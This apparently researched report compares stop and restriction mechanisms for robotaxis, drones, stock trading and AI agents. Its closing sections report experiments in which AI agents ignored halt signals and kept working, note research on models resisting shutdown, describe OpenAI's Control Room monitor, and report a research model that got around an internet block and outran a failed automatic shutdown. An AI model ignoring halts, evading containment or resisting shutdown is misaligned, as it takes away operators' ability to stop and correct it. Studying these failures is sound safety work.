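Texas took a different approach from California. Its cities have little authority over driverless cars, but since May 28, 2026, companies have had to register with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The same law also requires them to give the state a plan for how emergency responders should deal with their vehicles, and it lets the department suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. These powers give the state leverage after an incident, but they don't give a dispatcher in Austin a way to clear a street while one is happening.

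There is little published evidence on how well California's power has worked since July. Companies must report when a car gets stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the reporting duties described by the California State Assembly do not cover the number of geofencing messages or how quickly cars left. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether cities rarely need the power, find it too slow, or have not yet set it up. San Francisco had asked in 2025 for a standing group of officials to discuss issues including how well manufacturers responded to the messages.

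### Remote orders or better recognition

The short time available in an emergency supports Morrison's emphasis on recognition. A car that recognises a fire engine can give way at once, without waiting for a message that a busy crew may never send. Most ambulance calls end before anyone would consider closing the surrounding streets.

California's April 2025 draft would have required much more detail about recognition. Companies would have had to certify that their software could recognise every type of emergency vehicle in its area, and describe the distances and positions at which it did so, whether it relied on sight or sound, how they had tested it and how many tests they had run. Other provisions covered staying clear of the places where emergency vehicles enter, leave and park, and following the directions of people controlling traffic.

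Companies objected that emergency vehicles differ between jurisdictions. The DMV removed most of these provisions and now asks a company to certify that its vehicle is designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles and first responders, as traffic law requires. The objection is reasonable if companies must promise to recognise every emergency vehicle, but much weaker if they only have to disclose test results, which would show where recognition works and where it doesn't. The department can still demand information after an incident, such as a delayed ambulance, but that is too late to prevent it.

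The revised text also dropped the draft's proposal for a light or other indicator that would show first responders whether a vehicle was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. It required only an indicator inside the cabin. Companies argued that vehicle design was a matter for the federal regulator. SFMTA replied that the law did not require the deletion and that the deletion increased the danger to emergency workers. A firefighter deciding whether to walk in front of a stationary robotaxi needs to know whether it is about to move, and a geofencing message cannot provide that information.

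Remote orders are most valuable for hazards that a car cannot see, such as the gas leak. A car cannot tell from one parked fire engine that the department wants everyone out within 300 metres. A message can also stop a car from accepting a trip into the area, which is safer than having it turn round in a narrow street full of hoses.

Axios suggests that companies could also employ more remote staff to move cars out of the way quickly. This could help in unusual scenes that software misjudges, but staff also need time to understand the scene, and a major incident could involve dozens of cars at once. Remote staff can also make mistakes, as one did by giving the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

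A car should normally stay out of a street if either the message feed or its cameras indicate a closure. Obeying an outdated closure message adds a few minutes to the trip, but relying on the feed to enter a street that firefighters have blocked could kill someone. A car already inside the closed area needs a different rule, because the message to leave does not specify which exits are clear. It should follow an officer's directions, even if they briefly take it further into the mapped zone.

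Recognition should therefore come first for ambulances, hand signals and the first minutes of any emergency, but California's final rules specify it in less detail than geofencing. The geofencing power is a useful addition for larger and longer closures. The easiest way to improve it is to agree on a data format, so that one message from a dispatcher can reach every fleet in the city.

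## Airspace restrictions: warning the pilot or stopping the drone

California's emergency message goes to a few robotaxi companies, but an airspace restriction has to reach everyone who might fly a drone over the area. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announces restrictions mainly in notices written for human pilots. European governments must publish theirs as data that drone software can read. In either case, the software can warn the pilot or take over and stop the drone at the boundary.

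### Notices written for pilots

FAA (1997) defines a notice to airmen, or NOTAM, as a notice that gives pilots essential information that came too late to publish by other means. Many NOTAMs report a fact, such as a closed runway. Others impose a temporary flight restriction, which keeps some or all aircraft out of an area. FAA's *Chapter 20. Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* lists wildfires, disaster relief, accident sites and major sporting events among the reasons for a restriction. Police and fire departments can ask for a restriction, but the FAA decides and issues the NOTAM.

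A flight restriction is an order, because the FAA creates the restricted area by publishing the NOTAM. The rule on disasters and hazards, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Temporary Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Disaster/hazard Areas*, requires the NOTAM to designate the area and specify the hazard. An app that shows the area on a map only gives notice of it.

On January 16, 2026, the FAA issued a NOTAM that barred drones from flying near certain government sites and vehicles. The full text appears in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), which challenged the restriction in court. Its main parts decode as follows:

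| Text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FDC 6/4375 | Notice 4375 of 2026, from the FAA's Flight Data Center |
| NATIONAL SECURITY ADVISORY | The heading |
| ALL UNMANNED ACFT ARE PROHIBITED | No drones ("ACFT" means aircraft) |
| 3000FT LATERALLY AND 1000FT ABOVE | Within about 914 metres to the side and 305 metres above |
| FACILITIES AND MOBILE ASSETS | The things to keep away from, here buildings, ships and vehicles |
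| 2601161905-2710291430 | From 19:05 on January 16, 2026 to 14:30 on October 29, 2027, universal time |

A trained pilot can read this notice, but a program would have trouble. The heading labels it an advisory, although the text prohibits flights. The FAA's system also split the notice into four parts, with the first break in the middle of a legal citation. Part 1 ends with "49 USC SECTION" and the block of times, and the section number, 46307, comes in part 2 after a repeated heading. A program that joined the parts as they are would read 2601161905, from the block of times, as the section number. A language model could probably repair the citation, but it could not supply the coordinates, because the notice has none.

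In April the FAA replaced this notice with its *National Security Advisory for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations* (2026). The heading is almost the same, but drone operators now "ARE ADVISED TO AVOID" flying near the vehicles, and the distances are gone. The new notice has the code "PERM" instead of an end date. A program has to interpret the prose to find out that the January notice was an order and the April one is a recommendation. The April notice also includes a warning that federal agencies may seize or destroy a drone they consider a credible threat.

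### Zones published as data

EU law requires governments that restrict drones in a zone to publish the zone, with its period of validity, in a "common unique digital format". *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange* (2024), from the European aviation standards organisation EUROCAE, describes this duty and the need for a new data specification. A zone can prohibit drones, set conditions for flying or make flying easier, according to *Understanding how the new U-space will enable the safe integration of drones*, a leaflet from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

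If the invented gas leak happened in a Swiss town, a shortened record in the older format, ED-269, might look like this:

```
{
  "identifier": "GAS0001",
  "country": "CHE",
  "restriction": "PROHIBITED",
  "reason": ["EMERGENCY"],
  "applicability": [{
    "permanent": "NO",
    "startDateTime": "2026-12-08T13:00:00Z",
    "endDateTime": "2026-12-08T15:00:00Z"
  }],
  "geometry": [{
    "uomDimensions": "M",
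    "lowerLimit": 0,
    "upperLimit": 120,
    "horizontalProjection": {
      "type": "Circle",
      "center": [8.540, 47.370],
      "radius": 300
    }
  }]
}
```

The command, the boundary and the end time each have their own field, so ordinary code can check a planned flight against them.

ED-269, from 2020, is mainly a performance standard for geofencing, with one chapter on the data format. ED-318, published in February 2024, is a separate specification for the data that also covers data quality and how online services exchange zone data. EUROCAE wanted it partly because ED-269's data model could not describe some newer uses, such as airspace that is reassigned between drones and crewed aircraft during the day.

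Switzerland is preparing for the change from ED-269 to ED-318 with an open-source tool that detects new ED-269 files and converts them. The tool can't correct a boundary drawn in the wrong place. Unmanned Airspace's *Anticipating future needs* describes the new format as technically manageable and the quality of the original data as a continuing challenge.

### Clearing drones out of the way

In airspace that the EU calls U-space, drones may fly only with the support of digital services such as flight authorisation and traffic information. Companies called U-space service providers supply these services. If a helicopter needs to cross this airspace, air traffic control can temporarily take back part of it. This is called dynamic airspace reconfiguration.

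Teutsch and Petersen, in *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Manned and Unmanned Operations in Shared Airspace*, describe how this should work. Both are at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. An experienced controller, whom they call the manager, runs the process:

1. A pilot files a flight plan that crosses the drones' airspace. The manager prepares a request to take back the block that the aircraft needs.
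2. The manager sends the proposal to the other controllers and to the drones' service provider. The provider replies with an estimate of how long the drones need to leave.
3. The manager settles the change, if necessary after agreeing a different route with the pilot.
4. A shared information service publishes the change. The service provider works out which drone operators it affects and sends them a first alert about ten minutes ahead and a second at least two minutes ahead.
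5. The operators submit new flight plans and move their drones out. The provider follows the drones' positions and confirms when the block is empty.
6. The controllers guide the aircraft through. When the change ends, they confirm that the block is clear, and the provider tells the operators that they can use it again.

The block is "amber" from publication until the confirmations arrive, and during that time controllers do not send the aircraft in merely because the scheduled time has come. This is safer than California's two-minute rule for robotaxis, which covers only the company's instruction to its fleet.

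The second alert has to come early enough for a drone to reach the boundary. At ten metres a second, a drone covers 1.2 kilometres in two minutes, so one that is three kilometres inside the block would need five minutes. Teutsch and Petersen suggest sending the first alert about five times as far ahead as the second, so that drone's operator should receive it about 25 minutes before the change. In the gas leak, the delivery drone is 150 metres from the edge of the circle and could be out in 15 seconds, so almost all the delay would come from people and computers passing on the message.

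The two- and ten-minute figures are design targets, not measurements of how quickly drones leave, and they apply to changes that leave time to coordinate. The Dutch centre had already tested emergencies in 2022, in simulations of Rotterdam airport with real controllers. When a drone broke out of its permitted area, the manager had to accept the change at once and tell everyone afterwards.

Those simulations assumed that the drones' service provider always agreed to a change immediately. Teutsch and Petersen call this unrealistic, since a drone may not be able to leave in time. The simulations therefore provide little evidence of how operators would respond to a request, but they are good evidence that controllers can understand one on a screen. The controllers were satisfied with the display, though they had to coordinate with each other over an intercom. They asked for an automatic alert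 when a request came in and for better information on whether drones were still using the airspace.

### Geo-awareness and geofencing

Geo-awareness software compares a drone's position with the published zones and alerts the pilot before a possible breach. Geofencing changes the drone's path without pilot input. EU rules require geo-awareness on several classes of drone but leave geofencing optional. The standard EN 4709-003:2026, published in March 2026 and described in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, gives manufacturers a recommended way to meet the requirements for both functions. Any geofencing they include has to work smoothly with the drone's flight controls.

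A drone can warn its pilot only about zones it has loaded. The December 2020 draft of the standard assumed that pilots would load current data before take-off and that the data would not need updating during the flight. A drone built on that assumption would not warn its pilot about a zone created because of a gas leak that began five minutes after take-off. The pilot would have to learn about the zone another way, such as through a message from a U-space service provider. Warning the pilot and stopping the drone also both require the drone's position to be determined correctly, which a forged satellite-navigation signal can prevent.

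DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, has replaced geofencing with warnings. Its software used to block flights in certain zones, including those around major airports, unless the pilot first unlocked them through DJI. The company began removing these blocks in Europe in January 2024 and removed them in the United States in January 2025. Pilots in these zones now get a warning and can continue flying once they acknowledge it.

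DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and that the FAA does not require geofencing. It also pointed out that unlocking delayed emergency services and businesses that already had official permission. Drones now broadcast an identity, which helps the authorities find a pilot who breaks the rules.

Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, criticised the decision, saying there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. He was especially concerned about pilots who know little about airspace rules. Other critics objected to the timing, because days before the American announcement a drone had hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and put it out of service. DJI's blocks were still in place in the United States that day, so removing them did not cause the collision.

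There is little evidence on what has happened since. Reports to the FAA of drones near airports were about a quarter higher in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. But the reports rarely identify the make of drone, and widespread alarm about supposed drones over New Jersey in late 2024 had made people more likely to report one.

Hard geofencing is easiest to justify around the runways of busy airports, because the boundaries rarely change, few drone pilots have a reason to be there, and a collision could kill hundreds of people. DJI could have kept those blocks and made unlocking faster for pilots with permission. Warnings are better for zones with many exceptions or unreliable data. A wildfire falls between the two, because a stray drone can ground firefighting planes, but the fire moves and fire crews use their own drones. A block there would need frequent updates and a way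 for crews to unlock it immediately.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

A pilot who can see the drone can watch for helicopters and steer it out of their way. When the drone is 20 kilometres away, automated systems have to do more of the watching and steering. American drone companies currently need case-by-case waivers for most such flights. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with general rules, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

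The rule was not final on December 3, 2026, so the requirements below are still proposals. The rule had been under White House review since July 10, and the legal deadline was December 7 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The FAA proposes to rely on regulated companies called automated data service providers. Drone Industry Review (2025) describes two of their tasks: strategic deconfliction, which means comparing flight plans in advance so that drones do not get in each other's way, and conformance monitoring, which means checking that a drone in the air is keeping to its plan. According to DLA Piper (2025), the companies flying the drones would also need cybersecurity procedures, and some of their staff would have to pass government security checks.

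Neither task is enough to keep a drone out of a newly closed area. If the FAA closes the airspace over the gas leak while a delivery drone is on its way, the drone may follow its approved plan into the restricted area. Somebody has to enter the new zone into the system and send the drone a different route. The final rule would be more useful here if it set a time limit for both steps.

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. This would not apply near airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old plane without a transmitter would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it, which would be a considerable burden. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

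### A restriction that moves with unmarked cars

The January 2026 notice covered Department of Homeland Security (DHS) vehicles, including unmarked cars driven by immigration agents. Each car had a no-drone zone of about one square mile around it. The zones around sixty cars would have had a combined area roughly equal to that of Minneapolis, where immigration agents were carrying out a large operation at the time.

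Pilots could not check whether they were complying. According to DroneXL (2026), the zones did not appear on the FAA's restriction map or in the apps that pilots use to check airspace. A pilot could also take off legally and then break the rule without moving the drone. If a car two kilometres away drove towards a hovering drone at 50 kilometres an hour, the car's zone would reach the drone in about 78 seconds. The penalties included criminal charges, loss of the pilot's licence and destruction of the drone.

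Moving restrictions already existed for presidential motorcades. But the FAA publishes those beforehand, though sometimes at short notice, as Autonomy Global's *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* notes.

Robert Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis, challenged the notice in court on March 16. On April 10 he asked the court for interim relief, and five days later the FAA replaced the ban with the advisory. In September, civil liberties and media groups supported him in the ACLU's *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026). According to the brief, FAA officials had called the notice "ambiguous", and the agency had issued it after a single two-day email chain. The groups suspect that the notice's real purpose was to stop people filming immigration agents, mainly because of the timing and officials' hostile remarks about filming. This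 evidence makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it.

On September 21, with the case still before the court, Cope's (2026) *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction That Criminalized Recording Immigration* urged the judges to strike the notice down. The groups argue that the FAA could still punish pilots for flights made while the ban was in force. It is unclear which notice is current. *National Security NOTAM 6/3366*, from the model-aircraft pilots' association AMA, reports that a third notice replaced the advisory after one day and left out vehicles, but the groups' brief, written months later, names only the advisory.

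The government has a legitimate interest in stopping people from using drones to follow or attack its agents. Putting the zones in an app would reveal where the agents were, as DroneXL (2026) noted in January. More sophisticated designs have the same problem. If an app told a pilot only whether a particular spot was currently allowed, anyone who checked a grid of points across the city every few minutes could work out where the agents' cars were. A car could broadcast a warning to nearby drones, but then anyone with a receiver could identify an unmarked car.

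A fixed zone avoids this problem and is easy for software to check. Ryan (2026) reports in *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* that in October 2026 the government prohibited unauthorised drone flights within one nautical mile of the Mexican border. But a fixed zone that hides the agents' positions may have to be very large. A year earlier, at DHS's request, the FAA banned drones within 15 nautical miles of downtown Chicago, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres.

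When a zone's location has to stay secret, a pilot should not face prosecution for entering it. It is fairer to punish conduct that a pilot can recognise, such as deliberately following agents or interfering with their work. The groups' brief points out that existing rules already penalise interference with law enforcement and reckless flying.

### Ferguson, 2014

In August 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old, and large protests followed. The FAA restricted flights over more than 37 square miles at the request of the county police. The restriction lasted 12 days according to *AP Exclusive* (Associated Press, 2014) and 11 days according to *Officials deny Ferguson no-fly zone was designed to keep out media* (Los Angeles Times, 2014).

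The police said they had asked for the restriction because people had shot at their helicopter. But in recordings obtained by the Associated Press, an FAA manager said the police had "finally admitted it really was to keep the media out." Another manager called the shooting unconfirmed "rumors". The AP reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the police could not provide an incident report and confirmed that the helicopter was undamaged. The police still maintained that the reason was safety, and the head of the FAA denied that the agency had ever banned the media. The recordings are strong evidence that the police wanted to keep news helicopters away, though they don't rule out that the police also feared gunfire.

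The restriction applied to aircraft in general, although the 2026 brief describes it as a ban on drones. The dispute was about news helicopters, which were legally barred for only part of the period. A strict ban lasted 14 and a half hours. The FAA then switched to a milder restriction that let in aircraft carrying accredited journalists if they filed a flight plan first. No news organisation is known to have used this exception. The news director of one St. Louis television station said of it, "No one told us." An FAA official had predicted this on the recordings, saying that the milder restriction often kept the press out because journalists did not understand how it differed from a strict ban.

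The FAA had no category of restriction under which, as one manager complained, "everybody but the media is OK", so the police could not openly ban the press. They got much the same result because the exception for accredited news was hard to find. If the restriction had been published as a record with a field for exceptions, it could have shown "accredited news: allowed with flight plan" beside the boundary, and the station's staff might have noticed it.

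If the aircraft had been drones with hard geofencing, the software would have kept journalists out unless somebody had also programmed the exception. A warning would have let them check the rules and decide whether to fly. Neither would have revealed the police's second motive, which became public in November, after the restriction had ended. The FAA could make such requests easier to challenge in time by publishing who requested a restriction and what hazard they reported, and by requiring a new request every day or two. The need may soon grow, because the FAA has proposed letting operators of certain facilities apply for drone restrictions over their own property (Stanley, 2026, *Flight Restrictions Threaten to Smother Drone Journalism*).

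## Stop signals for trading systems and AI agents

A stock exchange can halt trading whether or not the traders' programs cooperate, because the trades take place on the exchange's own computers. An AI agent that logs in to a server with a person's password is harder to stop. The server usually can't tell the agent from the person, and a request to stop works only if the agent notices it and complies.

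### Halts on stock exchanges

American exchanges pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far too fast. Software calculates a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges must not execute trades outside it. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average for most of the day, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the lowest offer falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading.

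Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Trigger | What stops | How long |
|---|---|---|
| A stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That stock | At least 5 minutes |
| The index falls 7% before 3:25 p.m. | All stocks | 15 minutes |
| The index falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All stocks | 15 minutes |
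| The index falls 20% | All stocks | The rest of the day |

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

The exchange broadcasts each pause as a message with the stock's symbol, a reason code and a time, and trading programs normally stop sending orders when they receive it. If a program misses the message, its orders still can't execute on the exchange during the halt, because the exchange has stopped matching buyers with sellers. It either rejects new orders or keeps them for the auction that reopens the stock. Brokers must also stop trading the stock off the exchange, where the halt depends more on their compliance.

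Halts also do some harm. An investor who urgently needs cash can't sell during one, and people who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts.

### Broker limits and kill functions

Price halts are a poor way to deal with one faulty program, because they stop everyone from trading and start only after prices have moved. In 2010 the US securities regulator, the SEC, adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. According to SEC staff, the checks must block orders that exceed the customer's or broker's financial limits or that look mistaken or duplicated.

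The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also requires brokers to block orders for securities that they or their customers are restricted from trading. With limited exceptions, these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that sends orders through a broker therefore can't switch off the checks when its own program malfunctions.

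The brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, distinguishes between hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists common failings, including exempting some types of order from the checks and leaving temporary limit increases in place. FINRA recommends regularly testing whether hard blocks trigger.

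The EU explicitly requires a kill switch, which the American rule does not mention. Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue they use. Venues must have their own kill function, which they can use if a firm's systems have failed. They must also be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, though each venue sets its own thresholds.

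A kill function can't reverse completed trades. Suppose a program buys shares and then sells a futures contract to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If someone cancels the program's orders between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection. The same problem arose in the gas-leak example, when a halt interrupted the courier agent during a reassignment. A firm therefore also needs a plan for the positions that remain after a stop.

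### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no quick way to stop a faulty program on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a software update that a technician copied to only seven of eight servers. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the function. The 2012 update reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders reached the eighth server with that setting, Power Peg started sending orders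 without a working check for when to stop.

Knight's system produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and the volume of trading made it lag.

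Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Disconnecting the program would have required much less understanding of the fault. The SEC found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they passed a loss limit, but the system that sent the faulty orders had no similar control. The SEC suggests a simple check that compares the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, software making this comparison could have stopped the program even if no one knew about Power Peg.

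Price pauses would have been a weak substitute. In 75 of the 154 affected stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. Many of the other stocks may not have moved enough to trigger a pause, but Knight was losing money on them too. If the losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

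### A text signal for AI agents

Most servers that AI agents log in to have no equivalent of a trading halt. They can refuse the login, or let the agent in and treat it like any other user. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a third option called the Recuse Signal, a line of text that a server sends to an agent in the same channel as its data. The database in the courier example might send this:

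```
RECUSE/0.2 halt; reason=change-freeze; id=7f3a
If you are an AI agent, stop work and tell your operator.
```

The word after the version number is the instruction. "Deny" means the agent should withdraw, "throttle" that it should slow down, "warn" that it should take note and carry on, and "halt" that it should stop a task it has already started. Optional fields include a contact and an expiry time. To fail closed, an agent that can't interpret the line should treat it as "deny".

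The signal is a request, like robots.txt, and Munirathinam stresses that it is not a security measure. It arrives while the agent is using the server, unlike permission manifests, which an agent has to fetch separately from a website.

Munirathinam built versions for three common systems. On a remote-login server, the line appears in the login message. A database can attach it to its reply to a query. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, it appears as a warning when an agent tries to change something, but not when the agent only reads. The Kubernetes version fails open so that a fault in the warning component can't freeze the whole system.

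Under the rules for "halt", an agent must not carry on merely because its task is incomplete, but it may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state. The courier agent could therefore write the missing assignment before stopping, but could not move on to the next courier.

### What agents did at login

Munirathinam tested whether agents obey the signal by asking five models to find out how much disk space was free on a server. The login details worked, so the signal was the only obstacle. Each model had 20 trials with each of the three login instructions and 20 with no signal.

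Four of the models obeyed "deny" in 66 of 80 trials. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. The fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, read the notice in only three of its 20 trials and carried on each time. In the rest it mostly produced garbled output and never connected, so its results are weak evidence about obedience.

No agent withdrew in the 176 trials where it saw "throttle" or "warn", which both allow it to continue, so the agents did not treat every notice as a ban.

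The "throttle" signal had no measurable effect, but the task tested it poorly. Gemini, for example, ran a single command in 19 of 20 trials, with or without the signal. An agent that needs only one command has nothing to slow down, so a fairer test would give it hundreds of requests to make.

In 100 trials, no agent passed a "warn" notice on to its operator, although in 12 of those Llama had not registered the notice. This is a more serious problem, because the purpose of a warning is to tell the operator. A server owner who wants a person to know about tonight's maintenance should email them.

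### What agents did in the middle of a task

To test "halt", Munirathinam gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the longer task of checking a server's disk, memory, workload and busiest programs. The signal arrived after the agent's first or second command. It appeared at the end of the command's output in 20 trials and as a message in the agent's conversation in another 20.

Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. Every agent mentioned the signal when it was in the conversation, but none did when it was in the output. The agents that mentioned it still ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task.

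Munirathinam later repeated the version with the signal in the output, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials, and GPT-4o-mini again never stopped.

| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped mid-task, signal in output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

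Munirathinam concludes that agents cooperate less once they have started work because they are committed to finishing it. The OpenAI models fit this pattern, but Gemini stopped mid-task more often than it withdrew at login. This difference could be chance, since each figure comes from only 20 trials. The safer conclusion is that a model's behaviour at login does not predict what it will do mid-task.

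These are small experiments by one author, on one server, with short and harmless tasks. An agent that runs two more commands to read a server's memory use and then reports the halt may just be finishing its task, but continuing would matter far more if those commands deleted files. AI companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. Munirathinam published the code, and an operator can use it to test a new model before relying on it to halt when signaled.

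### Why agents carry on

An agent may fail to detect a signal, detect it and continue, or give priority to its operator's instructions. A single compliance rate does not distinguish between these problems, which need different solutions.

The agents that missed the halt were reading the output for disk space and memory figures. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, could extract the halt line from the output and present it as an instruction. That would probably help a model that overlooks stop signals but stops when it detects them. It would not have been enough for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which carried on even when the halt was in the conversation.

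If an agent notices a stop signal but continues anyway, the problem is in how the model was trained or the agent was built, and clearer wording may not fix it. Other research has found that some models resist being shut down before they finish a task. Until training reliably changes this, an operator needs a stop mechanism that the model can't override.

In a smaller experiment at login, Munirathinam tested how models responded when a server's "deny" notice conflicted with an operator's instructions. The OpenAI models each had five trials per condition. GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials when it had only the task and the notice, but went ahead in four of five when its instructions added that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew in all five trials with that addition.

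Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also withdrew in both of its trials with authorisation. It reasoned that the server was a more authoritative source on its own rules than a claim in the prompt. But in all its trials, the login message and the disk-space figures arrived together, so the agent had already run the command by the time it could read the refusal. To prevent anything, a "deny" notice has to arrive before the agent can act.

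### When permission should outrank a refusal

GPT-4o's decision to go ahead was arguably correct. If a server's owner really has authorised an agent to check the disk, a general notice against automated access should not stop it, because the owner has made an exception for that agent.

The agent had only a sentence claiming that the owner had agreed. An operator who does not own the server could write the same sentence, by mistake or to get past the notice. The agent should give the claim more weight if it can confirm that the operator controls the server and the permission covers the particular action. "The owner has authorised a read-only disk check on this server today" is better evidence than "you may use any system you need".

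An agent should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. If it wrongly refuses to check disk space, someone has to spend a minute doing it by hand, but if it wrongly deletes a production database, a company could lose a week of orders. If it is unsure, it should ask its operator before doing anything it can't undo, even if it has a plausible claim to permission.

An agent should defer more to a halt than to a standing refusal, because the halt may reflect something that happened after the operator gave permission. Suppose a database administrator discovers an intruder at 14:05 and halts all agents. An operator who gave an agent permission that morning did not know about the intruder, so the agent should stop and let the operator contact the administrator. If earlier permission were a reason to ignore the halt, every agent would have one, since each has permission to do its task.

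As with websites, the server's authority should cover only what its owner controls. If the courier firm's database halts the agent, the agent should stop changing assignments, but it may still need to warn couriers who are cycling towards the gas. Likewise, a halt from one supplier's website should not end a whole shopping trip. This limit also reduces the damage from a forged halt.

It is better to settle the conflict before it reaches the model. Munirathinam's Kubernetes version has a list of exempt accounts, and in a live test an exempt administrator did not see the signal. An owner who wants one agent to check disks can give it its own exempt account, limited to that job. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether a sentence in its prompt is true, and the owner can withdraw the exemption later.

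### Building the stop into the harness

The harness can enforce a halt even if the model would not follow the signal itself. Normally, an agent runs in a loop in which the model requests an action, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Munirathinam added code that checks each result for the halt signal and, if it finds one, ends the loop before the model gets another turn.

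In a simulated task with six models, this code stopped the agent in all 120 trials. When the same models had to stop voluntarily, they did so in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100. One of those five was Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than the Claude in the login tests. Agents that had to stop voluntarily took 195 actions after the signal, while those stopped by the code took none.

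The perfect score is a result of the design, because the code always ends the loop when it reads the signal. The trials show that the code worked with six models' ways of requesting actions, but they didn't test the models' willingness to stop. The code also never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 trials without a halt, but those trials used ordinary output. An agent asked to summarise a web page about the Recuse Signal might stop by mistake when it reached an example of a halt.

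Ending the loop at once also prevents the agent from dealing with unfinished work. The harness could allow the courier agent one more action, restricted to completing or undoing the current change, and then end the loop. Knight's program would have needed an immediate stop because it averaged about 1,500 trades a second.

A harness stop works only if the agent's operator, who runs the harness, has installed the code for it. A server owner who can't count on this has to act more like a stock exchange and cancel the agent's password or close its connection.

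### OpenAI's Control Room

An AI company that runs both the model and the computers it runs on can put the stop at a deeper level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers work such as training, evaluation and data processing.

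凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a problem, it either alerts staff or has the job paused, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
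4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working again. An outage therefore interrupts all the research jobs it covers, which is expensive but safer than letting them run without a working stop. OpenAI has other ways to take a model offline in its public services.

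On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got around a block on internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

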